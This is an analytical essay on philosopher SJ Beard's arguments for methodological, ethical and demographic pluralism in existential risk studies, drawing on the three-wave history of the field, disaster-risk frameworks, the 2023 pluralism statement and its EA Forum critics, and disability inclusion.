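# SJ Beard's case for pluralism and diversity in existential risk studies

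## SJ Beard and the three waves of existential risk research

Existential risk studies (ERS) is the academic study of how humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its prospects, and how to make that less likely. SJ Beard, a Cambridge philosopher, argues that the field should be pluralist, using many methods, taking many ethical outlooks seriously and bringing in kinds of people who are now largely missing from it. According to *Dr SJ Beard*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), Beard took a doctorate at the London School of Economics and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Beard spent a decade at CSER, according to Cherry's (2025) *Book review* of Beard's *Existential Hope*, and in that time co-edited *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).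 According to Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, Beard is now a research affiliate at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and a senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, even if millions of people survived. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. It started with donations to poverty charities and grew into a major funder of existential risk studies. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Many people who study existential risk are longtermists, and many longtermists belong to EA, but people can study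 existential risk without being either. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has a reason to prevent an event that would kill them all.

Much of Beard's case rests on *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field that they wrote with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who later published an essay called "Against Longtermism". The history first appeared in 2020, and Beard reprinted it as the opening chapter of the 2024 anthology. Beard and Torres (2024) divide ERS into three "waves", by which they mean paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense, or sets of concepts and practices that researchers share. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their key terms, which values motivate them, how they classify risks and what methods they use.

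### The first wave

Novelists and scientists imagined the end of humanity long before it became a field of research. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), everyone dies except the narrator. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and his colleagues modelled the "nuclear winter" that soot from burning cities could cause. Beard and Torres treat all this as prehistory because most of these writers dealt with one threat at a time. They date the field itself to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

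Bostrom brought the separate threats under one definition. He wrote that an existential risk is one whose outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition was new. Earlier writers had mostly feared the deaths, whereas Bostrom counted the future that would be lost. By that measure, wars and famines are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", the phrase from which Beard and Torres took their title.

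The two authors identify two commitments that affect how bad the loss looks. One is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, so adding happy people to the world improves it. To estimate how many people there could be, Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies holds 10¹³ stars and that the region around an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ people a century. If simulated minds count too, his figure rises to 10³⁸. The other commitment is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to pass beyond their biological limits. Transhumanists had a particular reason to worry, because the technologies they expected to bring about their utopia, such as superintelligent AI, were also among the most likely to kill everyone.

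These values shape Bostrom's classification. He sorted existential catastrophes by outcome into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humans survive but never become posthuman), shrieks (a posthuman future far narrower than it might have been) and whimpers (a posthuman civilisation that slowly loses what we value). A world of healthy, contented people who stayed human for ever would be a crunch, though readers who are not transhumanists may well doubt that this is a catastrophe.

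First-wave researchers mostly adopted the scientists' habit of tracing each risk from a single main cause. They added anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own position in space and time. Its best-known product is the doomsday argument. About 60 to 100 billion people have lived so far, and this example uses the higher figure. If a person alive now is a random draw from all humans who will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total is 200 billion, and one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Our early position therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to one, and we should expect extinction sooner than we did before. Beard and Torres report that researchers in the field widely accept such arguments and that outsiders are generally sceptical.

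They credit the first wave with a holistic view of the subject and a clear research programme. Its main limit, in their view, is that few other people share its values. They write that most people will probably think the field absurd if its goal is to master nature, explore posthuman life and create some 10⁴⁶ future people. That leaves researchers with a short list of mostly technological risks and fewer partners to work with. They give no survey evidence for this predicted reaction, and they say it need not count against the truth of the first wave's claims.

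### The second wave

EA supplied the next set of ideas, along with most of the money. The movement took shape after 2009 around groups such as Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded. Its members had learned from Peter Singer that our duty to help strangers doesn't depend on how far away they are. Many of them applied the same idea to people who are distant in time. If most people who will ever live are still to come, someone who wants to help as many people as possible should work on the future, and the most obvious way to do that is to make sure humanity has a future. Nick Beckstead set out this position at length in a doctoral thesis and called it longtermism.

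Beard and Torres stress that EA had no built-in commitment to transhumanism. Longtermists could value art, science or romance as well as happiness, provided that they wanted as much as possible of whatever they valued. In 2015 Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed redefining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, partly because they thought Bostrom's definition dealt badly with a global dictatorship that oppresses people for a long time and then falls. They also coined the term "existential hope" for events that bring a large gain, which is also the title of Beard's 2025 book. A minority moved further from Bostrom and put avoiding vast future suffering ahead of avoiding extinction.

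Second-wave researchers held that a rational person picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation needs probabilities for events that have never happened. Bayesian probability provides them by treating a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can state on very little evidence and revise as more comes in. Expert surveys, simple models and openly stated best guesses therefore became common in these years. To choose among risks, EA members asked how neglected, tractable and important each one was, and many settled on AI safety.

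Beard and Torres judge that this wave's greatest contribution was resources. EA backing sustained existing institutes and helped to found new ones, among which they list CSER, where Beard was working when the history came out. Their complaint resembles the one they make about the first wave. EA reasoning is impersonal because it weighs the well-being of people who may never exist alongside that of people who do. Beard and Torres say that most philosophers reject this, and they quote Amia Srinivasan's objection that responsibility, kindness and dignity hardly survive this way of thinking. They again leave open whether effective altruists are right, but they are concerned that an uncommon ethical view has shaped which risks researchers think important and whom they can work with. They also cautiously suggest that some researchers may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear of driving funding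 away.

### The third wave

When Beard and Torres wrote in 2020, effective altruists with longtermist convictions were a large part of the field and "maybe a significant majority". The third wave was newer, and grew partly because the field's expansion had attracted earth scientists, disaster scholars and policy specialists. They were used to thinking about complex systems, in which a small shock can trigger feedback and cause disproportionate change. In an early example from 2014, the risk scholar Seth Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined the idea of existential risk with that of planetary boundaries, limits beyond which environmental change becomes dangerous. They asked how far global systems could shift before humanity lost its ability to adapt. Third-wave researchers care less about which hazard strikes first and more about what makes societies fragile. Beard and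 Torres credit them with reviving interest in climate change and ecological loss, and with drawing attention to "medium-term" dangers of AI, such as malicious use, alongside the older fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

The third wave has no common ethical doctrine. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, offers one alternative to maximising future value. In her view, extinction is bad because of the harm that *going* extinct does to living people, not because of the value lost by *being* extinct. If she is right, the moral difference between a catastrophe that kills everyone and one that spares some people largely disappears, and slow problems such as soil erosion deserve far more attention. Her view is as definite as Bostrom's, so it is not pluralist by itself. The wave is ethically plural because people with such different views work on the same problem without first settling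 which is correct.

This makes the third wave's definitions somewhat looser, as Beard and Torres concede. Many third-wave authors simply name the outcome they have in mind, such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, or use the broader term "global catastrophic risk". One definition of that term requires the death of about a tenth of the world's population, while others require only "serious damage" or "significant harm". Beard and Torres also concede that Baum and Handoh's framework remains underdeveloped.

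They caution that the waves are not cohesive schools, that individual scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind, and that no wave has replaced another. Cotton-Barratt, for example, helped write the second wave's definition and reappears among the third wave's classifiers of risk. Bostrom reappears there too, with a scheme that they think still puts hazards first. They place themselves "squarely" in the third wave and say that both of the now dominant paradigms, EA longtermism and systems thinking, offer valuable insights. They hope at the start that the waves will prove complementary, but at the end they call these two paradigms "in many ways incompatible".

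### Beard's later versions

Beard (2023) retells this history alone in *Afterword*, at the end of *The Era of Global Risk*, keeping the outline but changing some details. Beard assigns Bayesian reasoning to the first wave, together with utilitarianism and transhumanism. The second wave now has "a far weaker set of assumptions", a wish to reach a wider audience and some "committed funders", but Beard does not mention effective altruism. These changes matter for the argument because the joint history found much the same narrowness in both of the first two waves, while *Afterword* finds it mainly in the first.

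Beard's description of the third wave has become more political. They describe a move from separate risks to the connected drivers of a single overall risk, and they want researchers to work with experts from other disciplines, "traditions, and cultures". They treat global injustice as a proper concern alongside utilitarian efficiency, and include government from below as well as from above. In the 2020 history, the call for a more diverse field appeared in a separate section on the future. By 2023, Beard was including it in the description of the third wave itself.

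In a third version, Beard and Rachel Bronson, who then led the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, traced the true foundation of the subject to scientists and philosophers working during and just after the Second World War. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, also include people whom the three-wave story omits, such as Martin Luther King Jr., who tied nuclear disarmament to racial equality, and indigenous peoples who resisted the use of their lands for nuclear tests. When the history begins in 1945 rather than 2002, the transhumanists look like one episode in a longer and more varied history, and variety no longer looks new. Even "Ripples" includes some of this earlier history, since it records that the Club of Rome published the first global systems models in 1972, thirty years before the first wave.

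### The history as an argument

Even if the three-wave account is accurate in every detail, it would show only that the field has become more varied, not that the change was good. Growth alone might explain the variety, since funding more researchers brings in the methods they already know, whether or not those methods suit the problem. Arguing from this history to pluralism also requires some evidence that the narrower field missed things a broader one would have caught.

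Beard and Torres give one such case. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie included "risks from philosophy" in his survey of threats, such as the belief that it is wrong to have children. Beard and Torres say that this attention to ideology vanished with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which was almost entirely about technology, and that the question of who would willingly destroy the world became a serious topic only in 2017. If they are right, this was a real loss, and it fits their thesis well. But it is a single case, and they credit one of themselves, Torres, with reviving the topic.

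Their position inside the third wave also shows in how they write about it. They end their accounts of the novelists, the concerned scientists and the first two waves by discussing limits, but they end their account of the third with two lessons for everyone else. They mention the third wave's weaknesses only briefly, and never ask whether a field without agreed definitions can tell if it is making progress. A longtermist would have written the last chapter differently, but none of this makes the history false, and they are open about where they stand.

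The complaint about unshared values seems to apply more to the field's priorities than to its central aim. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a write-up of a podcast interview with Beard, lists several arguments for giving existential risk more attention, which appeal to, for instance, the deaths of billions of living people or a debt to the ancestors who built what we have. Beard and Torres also accept that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing extinction. An outsider can therefore share the field's central aim without accepting total utilitarianism or the founders' other values. The disagreement is about how much weight extinction should carry against lesser disasters, and therefore about which risks come first. The founders' values may well have made a large difference to those judgments.

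Beard acknowledges that others tell the story differently and names two examples. One is the work of Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, which "Ripples" draws on for its prehistory. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, connects the idea of extinction to the philosophical separation of facts from values. Once people stopped believing that nature guarantees value, they could see that reason and value would disappear along with the beings who reason and care, and survival became humanity's own responsibility. In this version, concern for the long-term future is part of the mainstream of modern thought, and the transhumanists of 2002 inherited it late. The other example is *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who call the field's founding paradigm "techno-utopian" and criticise it much more harshly than Beard and Torres do. Beard and Hobson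 (2024), in their *Introduction* to the anthology, present it as the second chapter, directly after "Ripples". Torres now also uses a different scheme, described in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), which divides the past into "existential moods" according to whether people at a given time think extinction possible, likely or near. This scheme is based on what the public believed about the danger and gives little weight to the ethical commitments of a few dozen researchers.

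## Why Beard supports many methods and many ethical views

Beard's argument for using many methods starts from a weakness in the method that the field's founders adopted from earlier scientists. Beard and Torres call this method the etiological approach. A researcher sorts risks by main cause, such as an asteroid, an engineered virus or a superintelligent machine, traces the chain of events from that cause to catastrophe, and looks for a way to break the chain, which gives governments something definite to do.

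Beard and Torres think it works only if a disaster can come about by one or a few routes, and if those routes are simple enough to model so that someone can design a remedy. An asteroid strike comes close to meeting both conditions. But if a country goes hungry because of a drought, a war and a government that nobody trusts, ending the drought may not end the hunger, because the other causes can still produce it.

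The approach may also affect which risks researchers notice. Beard and Torres cite Karin Kuhlemann's observation that the field has favoured "epistemically neat" risks, meaning those that fit easily into an existing discipline. Slow problems such as freshwater scarcity need several disciplines, so they attract less attention, however dangerous they are.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers had an alternative, and three legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen brought it into the field. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper they first presented in 2016, divide every risk into three parts. The hazard is the outside source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in our social, political, economic or legal systems that makes us more likely to succumb, and exposure is the point of contact between the two. An earthquake, for example,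 threatens a town only if its buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that size and the town lies in an earthquake zone. They write the relation as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The terms have no units, so nobody can calculate a risk this way. But multiplying them implies that if any of the three is close to zero, so is the risk. People who can do nothing about a hazard may therefore still be able to remove most of the danger.

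Beard and Torres illustrate the difference with the example of a supervolcanic eruption, in which debris in the atmosphere blocks sunlight around the world and harvests fail. A researcher who thinks only about the hazard will study the volcano and ask whether anyone could predict or prevent the eruption. Researchers have proposed ways to deal with supervolcanoes, but in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe many of these ideas as ambitious and untested.

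Beard and Torres name global crop failure as the vulnerability. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the vulnerability is more exactly whatever turns a lost harvest into mass death. Liu and colleagues list several such weaknesses, including the world's dependence on a few staple crops and the lack of public investment in foods that people could produce during a volcanic winter. Governments could work on both long before any eruption. The exposure is the loss of sunlight, which is so dangerous because it happens everywhere at once. Other regions can send food after a regional crop failure, but they may have none to spare after a global one.

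Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER added another scheme in 2018, which Beard and Torres summarise. It has three factors: a critical system that a threat pushes past its safety boundary, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit either. In the eruption these might be the food supply, airborne debris and governments that do not coordinate. The spread mechanism is a useful addition because asteroids, comets and cities burning after a nuclear war could block the sun in the same way. A way to feed people without sunlight would therefore reduce the harm from all of these threats. A researcher using the etiological approach would also find this shared link by carefully tracing each causal chain, but the approach gives a volcanologist little reason to compare notes with a nuclear strategist.

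Liu and colleagues also use their scheme to find dangers that involve no spectacular hazard, the "boring apocalypses" of their title. Historical studies suggest that a small shock can bring down an already fragile society. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to a parallel in research on mass extinctions, which indicates that ecological communities had lost resilience before an asteroid or volcano destroyed them. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. Nuclear states that keep missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher chance of accidental war because they think readiness deters their enemies. Diplomats and lawyers might be able to fix that kind of vulnerability, which engineers can't.

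A government that has paid for a simple technical fix, such as more vaccine factories, may think it has dealt with the problem and stop there. Beard and Torres conclude that working on hazards alone could increase the overall threat by creating a false sense of security. This could happen, but it is a conjecture, and both they and Liu and colleagues give only hypothetical examples.

Liu and colleagues concede that a few hazards would be so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable, and that the only defence against these is to deal with the hazard itself. They present their scheme as an addition to hazard research. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise argue that the best way to classify risks depends partly on the purpose. Avin and colleagues' scheme is for researchers, while another team's colour-coded scale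 is meant for policymakers, who need less detail.

Researchers can use many methods without treating them all as equally good. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, a reply to Seth Baum about how to estimate the likelihood of existential hazards, Beard and co-authors accept that rigorous methods tend to be less accessible. But they think the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible, and that what a researcher can properly claim depends on the context in which they produce the estimate.

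### The 2023 statement

The case for many ethical views appears most fully in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman 2023), which Beard signed but did not draft. Its principal author, Gideon Futerman, set out what 18 people could broadly agree on after a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held in May 2023. The group released the statement on 15 August. The signatories say they do not all endorse every point, so Beard's signature shows support for its general position but not for each sentence.

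The signatories first argue that there is too little evidence for anyone to make a decisive case for a single approach, since much of the field's reasoning rests on new ideas and unexplored models. Because different starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, they think it prudent to "hedge our bets" and follow several lines of inquiry. They add that scientific creativity matters more under such uncertainty and does better in diverse communities.

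The hedging argument also needs the premise that each extra researcher on an approach adds less than the last, which Beard does not state. Suppose one approach has a 70% chance of being right and its rival 30%. If each extra researcher added as much as the last, a field that wanted the most expected progress would put everyone on the likelier approach. If progress instead grew with the square root of the number of researchers, the best division of 100 people would be about 84 and 16. Diminishing returns are plausible in research, so the argument seems sound, but it is compatible with a very unequal split, and someone who is fairly confident in one approach could accept it and change little.

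A further reason is that disagreement can produce ideas that no participant would have had alone. The signatories don't expect everyone to converge on one truth, and they think settling early on a single course of action may be unwise. They give no example, but Futerman offered a plausible though untestable one in the online discussion that followed. He would bet that a single community actively debating both geoengineering and AI would have been much quicker to explore simply pausing or stopping work on human-level AI.

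Their political reason is that reducing risk means using power, and using power takes allies. Different risks may have similar political causes, and people with different outlooks may want the same policy. The signatories hope for "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a person who cares about future generations and one who cares only about the living could both vote for safer laboratories. This is a good reason to form alliances, but allies can work together on a law without belonging to the same research field.

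The last reason is that what counts as an existential catastrophe, and what people should sacrifice to avoid one, depends on what they value. Cremer and Kemp raise the same difficulty in *Democratising Risk* when they ask how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that affect people with other values. The signatories say they are all at least somewhat unsure which ethical theory is best. The theories may turn out to agree or be irreconcilable, and many signatories think nobody can ever settle the question. The signatories conclude that the field should listen to people with different ethical views and give them some power. Many signatories also consider this a matter of justice, whether or not it improves the research.

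Uncertainty alone doesn't show how much power each view should have. A person can doubt utilitarianism and still think it more likely to be true than any rival. The argument is strongest against a field in which one outlook shapes nearly every decision, which is how Beard and Torres describe the influence of EA in the second wave, but it is much less helpful for deciding what should replace that dominance.

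### What the signatories ask for and what it would cost

The signatories want the field to draw on disciplines it has neglected, including political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology, sociology, and science and technology studies, which examines how research and society affect each other. They also want a more diverse membership, more respect for people outside the groups that usually count as experts, and more thought about which work should go through peer review and which belongs on blogs and forums. Perhaps most consequentially, they want the whole community to share the power to fund research. They think a few funders now hold that power, and that no individual can represent enough points of view. Futerman later suggested sharing it through a lottery among all proposals that meet a certain standard.

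The signatories acknowledge that a plural community would take time, money and energy that people could spend on something else, and that those with the most influence would have to give some of it up. There would also be more conflict, and researchers would be slower to reach similar views, including on which risks should come first. The signatories judge that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but they do not try to measure either.

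The drawbacks of pluralism probably vary with the kind of activity. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) urge researchers to reflect on their field as a community, as a science and "as a project pursuing change". Their questions include how scholars should choose which risks to prioritise, what harm the field itself might do, how it could have a coherent scientific approach and how greater diversity could help it. They explore why different people might answer differently, but offer no definitive answers.

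The statement describes existential risk studies as a community, a science and a project for change, and these can accommodate different amounts of disagreement. A community can live with deep disagreement for a long time. People in a science may disagree about theories, but they need some common standards of evidence to learn from each other's results. A project for change sometimes has to choose, since a government can't both fund a programme and refuse to fund it. Pluralism therefore seems easiest to defend for the community, and hardest when somebody has to make an urgent decision. The statement treats all three together, which makes its case look more uniform than it is.

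### Objections on the EA Forum

Futerman posted the statement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it got a cool reception. In one archived copy, the post has a net score of 29, while the most popular critical comment has 59. Futerman replied at length, but he spoke for himself, so his answers are not evidence of what Beard thinks.

In the critical comment, a user named quinn complained of "applause-lighting", the use of words that invite approval without committing anyone to anything, and asked for lists of which neglected views deserve another look and which should stay neglected. John Halstead, who has written on geoengineering and existential risk, made the same point more forcefully. If differences are a strength, he wrote, the field should want more homophobes, more Trump supporters and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. Since the signatories plainly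 don't want all of these, he argued, they need to give readers a test for telling good diversity from bad, and without one they have said nothing that anyone disputes.

Futerman conceded that "the tent has to stop somewhere" and said he did not want racists, homophobes or ableists in the field. He also raised a problem for his own side by asking why the field should leave out people who expect God to bring about the apocalypse. He answered that members would have to negotiate the limits over time, and that the statement was vague because so many different people had to be able to sign it. When quinn asked how he could exclude racists while saying that he did not want agreement, he replied that racism is unethical and also drives away many people who would do good work. His reply is the beginning of a test, which would exclude whatever drives away more contributors than it brings in. But the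 test applies to how people treat each other and does not help in choosing between two research methods.

Futerman was more specific about methods. He suggested a study of existential risk centred on vulnerability, maps of how failures spread to show where to intervene, and research on which organisations produce the most risk and how to limit their power to do so. He also mentioned borrowing ethnography, the close observation of people at work, from science and technology studies. These suggestions partly fill quinn's first list. He supplied little for the second, though he doubted that purely technical work on aligning AI gains much from being fully inside the field, and added that many signatories would probably disagree.

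Halstead also charged that every appeal to diversity he had seen on the forum was really an appeal to fold EA into left-wing movements, naming the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and that this was the main aim of CSER's dissenters. Futerman answered that the statement was about existential risk studies, not EA, and that the charge was false about CSER's work. He cited the papers by Liu and colleagues and by Avin and colleagues, which are about classifying risks and contain no protest programme. Halstead stood by his claim, but Futerman had the stronger argument on this point.

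Another of Halstead's arguments is harder to answer. He estimates that EA makes up less than 1% of all the movements that try to do good, and that nearly all the others already lean left. If EA became more like them, it would be more varied internally, but the world would lose a distinctive point of view. Futerman replied that he wanted EA to take part in a wider field, not disappear into it, but this helps only if EA's members can keep their own approach once they have less control over the money.

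A user named Larks asked how the field might attract more conservatives. Futerman warned against reducing politics to parties in one country, but he agreed that the field should include people on the right. He proposed a philosophy of risk reduction that drew on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century thinker who distrusted sudden breaks with inherited institutions. The idea is promising, but the objection to the statement still stands. If reducing risk needs broad political coalitions, then a lack of conservatives is a serious gap by the signatories' own reasoning, and they do not mention it when they list many kinds of diversity.

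A commenter who seemed to know CSER well raised a warning in the discussion of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. CSER was meant to have room for unorthodox views, the commenter wrote, but some groups there are much more activist than others and crowd out quieter dissenters. Outsiders then mistake the loudest dissent for the opinion of the whole centre, the commenter said, although many people there are indifferent to it or disagree. Futerman agreed that the tension was real and admitted to being "quite loud" himself. He hoped that spreading the power to fund research would help. That might protect people who lack money, but it would do less for people who don't like to argue in public.

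Halstead also saw a conflict between democracy and expertise. He asked whether a radical democrat would have to follow the majority if most people rejected climate science. Futerman admitted that he hadn't worked this out. He doubted that anyone can be an expert on catastrophes that have never happened, but he valued peer review for some purposes and thought the field should decide more deliberately when to use it.

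### After the statement

In March 2024, CSER (2024) published a second declaration, *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival*, with 27 named supporters, including Beard, Toby Ord, Luke Kemp, the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Only Beard and two others had also signed in 2023. The signatories ask for "contrasting views" and a high level of humility, and they come closer to answering Halstead's question about expertise. They write that scientific methods and peer review are essential for identifying and measuring a new threat, while everyone should have a say in how society responds. Under these principles, a majority could reject a climate policy but could not decide what the temperature record shows.

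They are also more direct about the field's past. They recall that eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and that others feared human "degeneration". They say the campaigns that followed greatly harmed people judged unfit to make their own reproductive choices. Futerman had mentioned that some readers criticised the 2023 text for failing to condemn eugenics explicitly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a separate research group, has also issued a statement supporting a pluralistic field.

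These declarations show that the idea has support well beyond Beard's immediate circle, but not that research has changed. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) follow Beard and Torres in describing a shift towards systems thinking. Sundaram and Mani both work at CSER, and Sundaram co-wrote *Seven Questions*, so their account is partly the view of people who favour the change. They also report a 2024 analysis that grouped the field's papers by shared references. Of its ten groups, one covers resilience and food security and another covers governance, but four still centre on AI, climate change, pandemics or biotechnology, much as the etiological approach would sort them.

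The Future of Humanity Institute, which had co-hosted the 2023 workshop, had closed by the time of the review. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. They searched only for work in English, which exaggerates the difference, but they also found no institution in Africa or Asia that explicitly focused on these risks.

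## Why Beard says reducing risk requires including everyone

Beard's fullest argument for widening the field's membership is about disability. In *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) argue that disabled people, and others whom societies marginalize, can do much to reduce existential risk, and that leaving them out makes everyone less safe. Sheri Wells-Jensen is a blind linguist who also works on opening space travel to disabled people. Beard is legally blind, with some usable sight, and neurodivergent, which means their brain works differently from most people's, as in autism or dyslexia.

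Beard and Wells-Jensen begin with a high school theatre class that Wells-Jensen was visiting. Just after she talked to the students about inclusion, their teacher asked them to improvise a scene in which a fire starts while they are in a living room with a blind companion. Some teams put the fire out and some let the house burn down, but every team had the others rescue the blind character, who never helped solve the problem. Beard and Wells-Jensen point out that a serious fire may cut off the lights and fill the house with stinging smoke, so a person used to moving around without sight could be the best guide to the door.

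A blind visitor in an unfamiliar building might be as lost as anyone else, so the story is weak evidence about real fires and better evidence of what the students took for granted. Wells-Jensen and Beard support wheelchair ramps on evacuation vehicles, sign language at public briefings and spare power for people who depend on electrical equipment, and object only to the assumption that someone who needs help cannot also give it.

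### The medical and social models of disability

That assumption fits what disabled people often call the medical model, in which a disability is a deficiency in a person's body or mind and the remedy is a cure. In the social model, people differ in what they can do, and a difference becomes a disability when a society assumes that everyone can do certain things. Wells-Jensen and Beard give the example of a wheelchair user who arrives at a building and finds stairs at the entrance. The problem is her body under the medical model and the stairs under the social model, since a ramp would let her and everyone else in.

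The social model resembles the disaster researchers' view of risk, in which a hazard does harm only where it meets a vulnerability. Wells-Jensen and Beard illustrate this with John Wyndham's novel *The Day of the Triffids*, the first book about existential catastrophe that Beard read. In the novel, venomous walking plants have been around for years, but they overwhelm humanity only after most people suddenly go blind. The plants are the hazard and the mass blindness is the vulnerability. The novel mentions people who were already blind, and so knew how to live without sight, only in passing, as useful for housework and breeding.

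A strict version of the social model is hard to apply to some conditions, such as chronic pain, which still hurts in a well-designed building. But the argument for inclusion depends only on the weaker claim that societies cause much of the disadvantage disabled people face and could remove it. Wells-Jensen and Beard report that unemployment among disabled people is at least two to three times as high as among others, and that it passes 90% in some parts of the world. Impairments alone can hardly explain such large differences between places. However, these figures come from a 2007 UN fact sheet, so they were already old in 2023.

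### Justice, talent and safety

Wells-Jensen and Beard claim that exclusion is unjust, wastes talent, and makes humanity less safe. These three claims need different evidence. Beard, writing alone in the *Afterword* to the same book, also describes inclusion as a matter of safety and resilience as well as justice and equity.

The claim about justice doesn't depend on existential risk. A society that could easily include people but keeps them out wrongs them, even if none of them would ever have prevented a catastrophe. This is a good reason for existential risk researchers to remove barriers, but it applies equally to researchers in other fields, such as medieval poetry.

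To support the claim about talent, Wells-Jensen and Beard cite estimates that about 20% of the world's people, or 1.6 billion, are disabled, and that 90% of disabled children in low- and middle-income countries do not go to school. Disabled candidates earn 2% of doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Comparing the 2% with the 20% somewhat exaggerates the exclusion, because disability becomes more common with age and most doctoral students are young, but age is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

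Some people point to Stephen Hawking, who helped to establish CSER, as proof that the barriers have gone. Wells-Jensen and Beard reply that Hawking could keep working because he received the support he needed, which is rare. They say his career shows how much humanity loses when others don't get that support.

Beard extends the point to other excluded groups with historical cases. In 1951 Alan Turing warned BBC listeners that machines might one day think better than humans. A few months later a burglary led the police to discover his relationship with a man, which set off the events that ended in his death in 1954. Rachel Carson faced prejudice about her sex, her being single and her cancer while publicising her work on ecological damage. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept refugee scientists such as Leo Szilard away from its more sensitive sites.

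These cases clearly show injustice, but it is harder to say how each exclusion affected safety. Many of the refugees ended up together in Chicago, where scientists later founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so their exclusion may even have helped bring critics of the bomb together.

The claim about safety also depends on what the newly included people would do. Wells-Jensen and Beard write that the more people work on our problems, the more chances we have of finding solutions. This is plausible if the new people do work on those problems, but better schools and fairer laboratories would also produce more people who can build dangerous technologies. Wells-Jensen and Beard do not discuss whether the gains would outweigh the losses, so their case is strongest where including people reduces harm directly, as in planning for disasters and recovering from them.

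### Who would rebuild after a catastrophe

Wells-Jensen and Beard use a rule of thumb that natural disasters injure about three people for each one they kill, while the usual assumption for wars is about nine. Suppose that a catastrophe kills 10% of humanity. With three injuries per death, 30% of the original population is injured, which is a third of the 90% who survive. With nine injuries per death, 90% is injured, which is every survivor. In general, if a catastrophe kills a share *d* of the population and injures *r* people for each death, then

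injured share of survivors = *r* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

They warn that the real ratios vary widely and may be rising over time. The ratios also can't hold in the very worst cases. With nine injuries per death, a death toll above 10% of the population would require more injured people than there are survivors, and with three the limit is 25%. A famine would not injure people the way an earthquake does, and many injuries heal. The range from a third to everyone is best read as an illustration.

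Their conclusion doesn't need numbers that high. If the same catastrophe left only one survivor in twenty with a lasting injury, that would add about 360 million people to those already disabled. A society that treated all of them as patients would lose their work just when it had the most rebuilding to do. Wells-Jensen and Beard conclude that people should act now to make sure injuries don't shut survivors out of this work. This is probably their best argument that inclusion makes humanity safer, because it depends on how many people could contribute and doesn't assume disabled people have any special talent.

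### Foresight and the value of different errors

Wells-Jensen and Beard think that disabled people may have special strengths, and give three examples from areas they have worked in. One is foresight, the systematic study of what may happen. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, tend to be open-minded, to believe that they can improve and to accept that chance plays a large part in life. Wells-Jensen and Beard expect these traits in people who are used to living in a world designed for others. As far as they know, neither the inventors of superforecasting nor its critics have considered whether disabled people are more likely to have them. Hardship might also make some people less open-minded, so the question needs data.

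Their other reason for including disabled people in foresight is that different perspectives can improve forecasts. This would hold even if disabled people were no better at foresight than anyone else. Superforecasters do best in teams whose members exchange different perspectives, and many forecasting methods combine several people's judgments into one. Different perspectives can produce new ideas, break up groupthink and expose a forecast to more kinds of criticism.

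Simple arithmetic shows when this helps. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two experts both say 120, so that their average is wrong by 20. A third person says 70, which is a worse answer than either expert's, yet the average of all three is about 103. If the third person had said 130 instead, the average would have risen to about 123 and the group would have done worse, although 130 is no further from the truth than 70. The exact relation for a simple average is

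(group's error)² = average of members' squared errors − variance of their answers

For a given level of individual accuracy, a group does better when its members disagree more. Adding members who think differently can still make the group do worse if their own errors outweigh the benefit of their disagreement.

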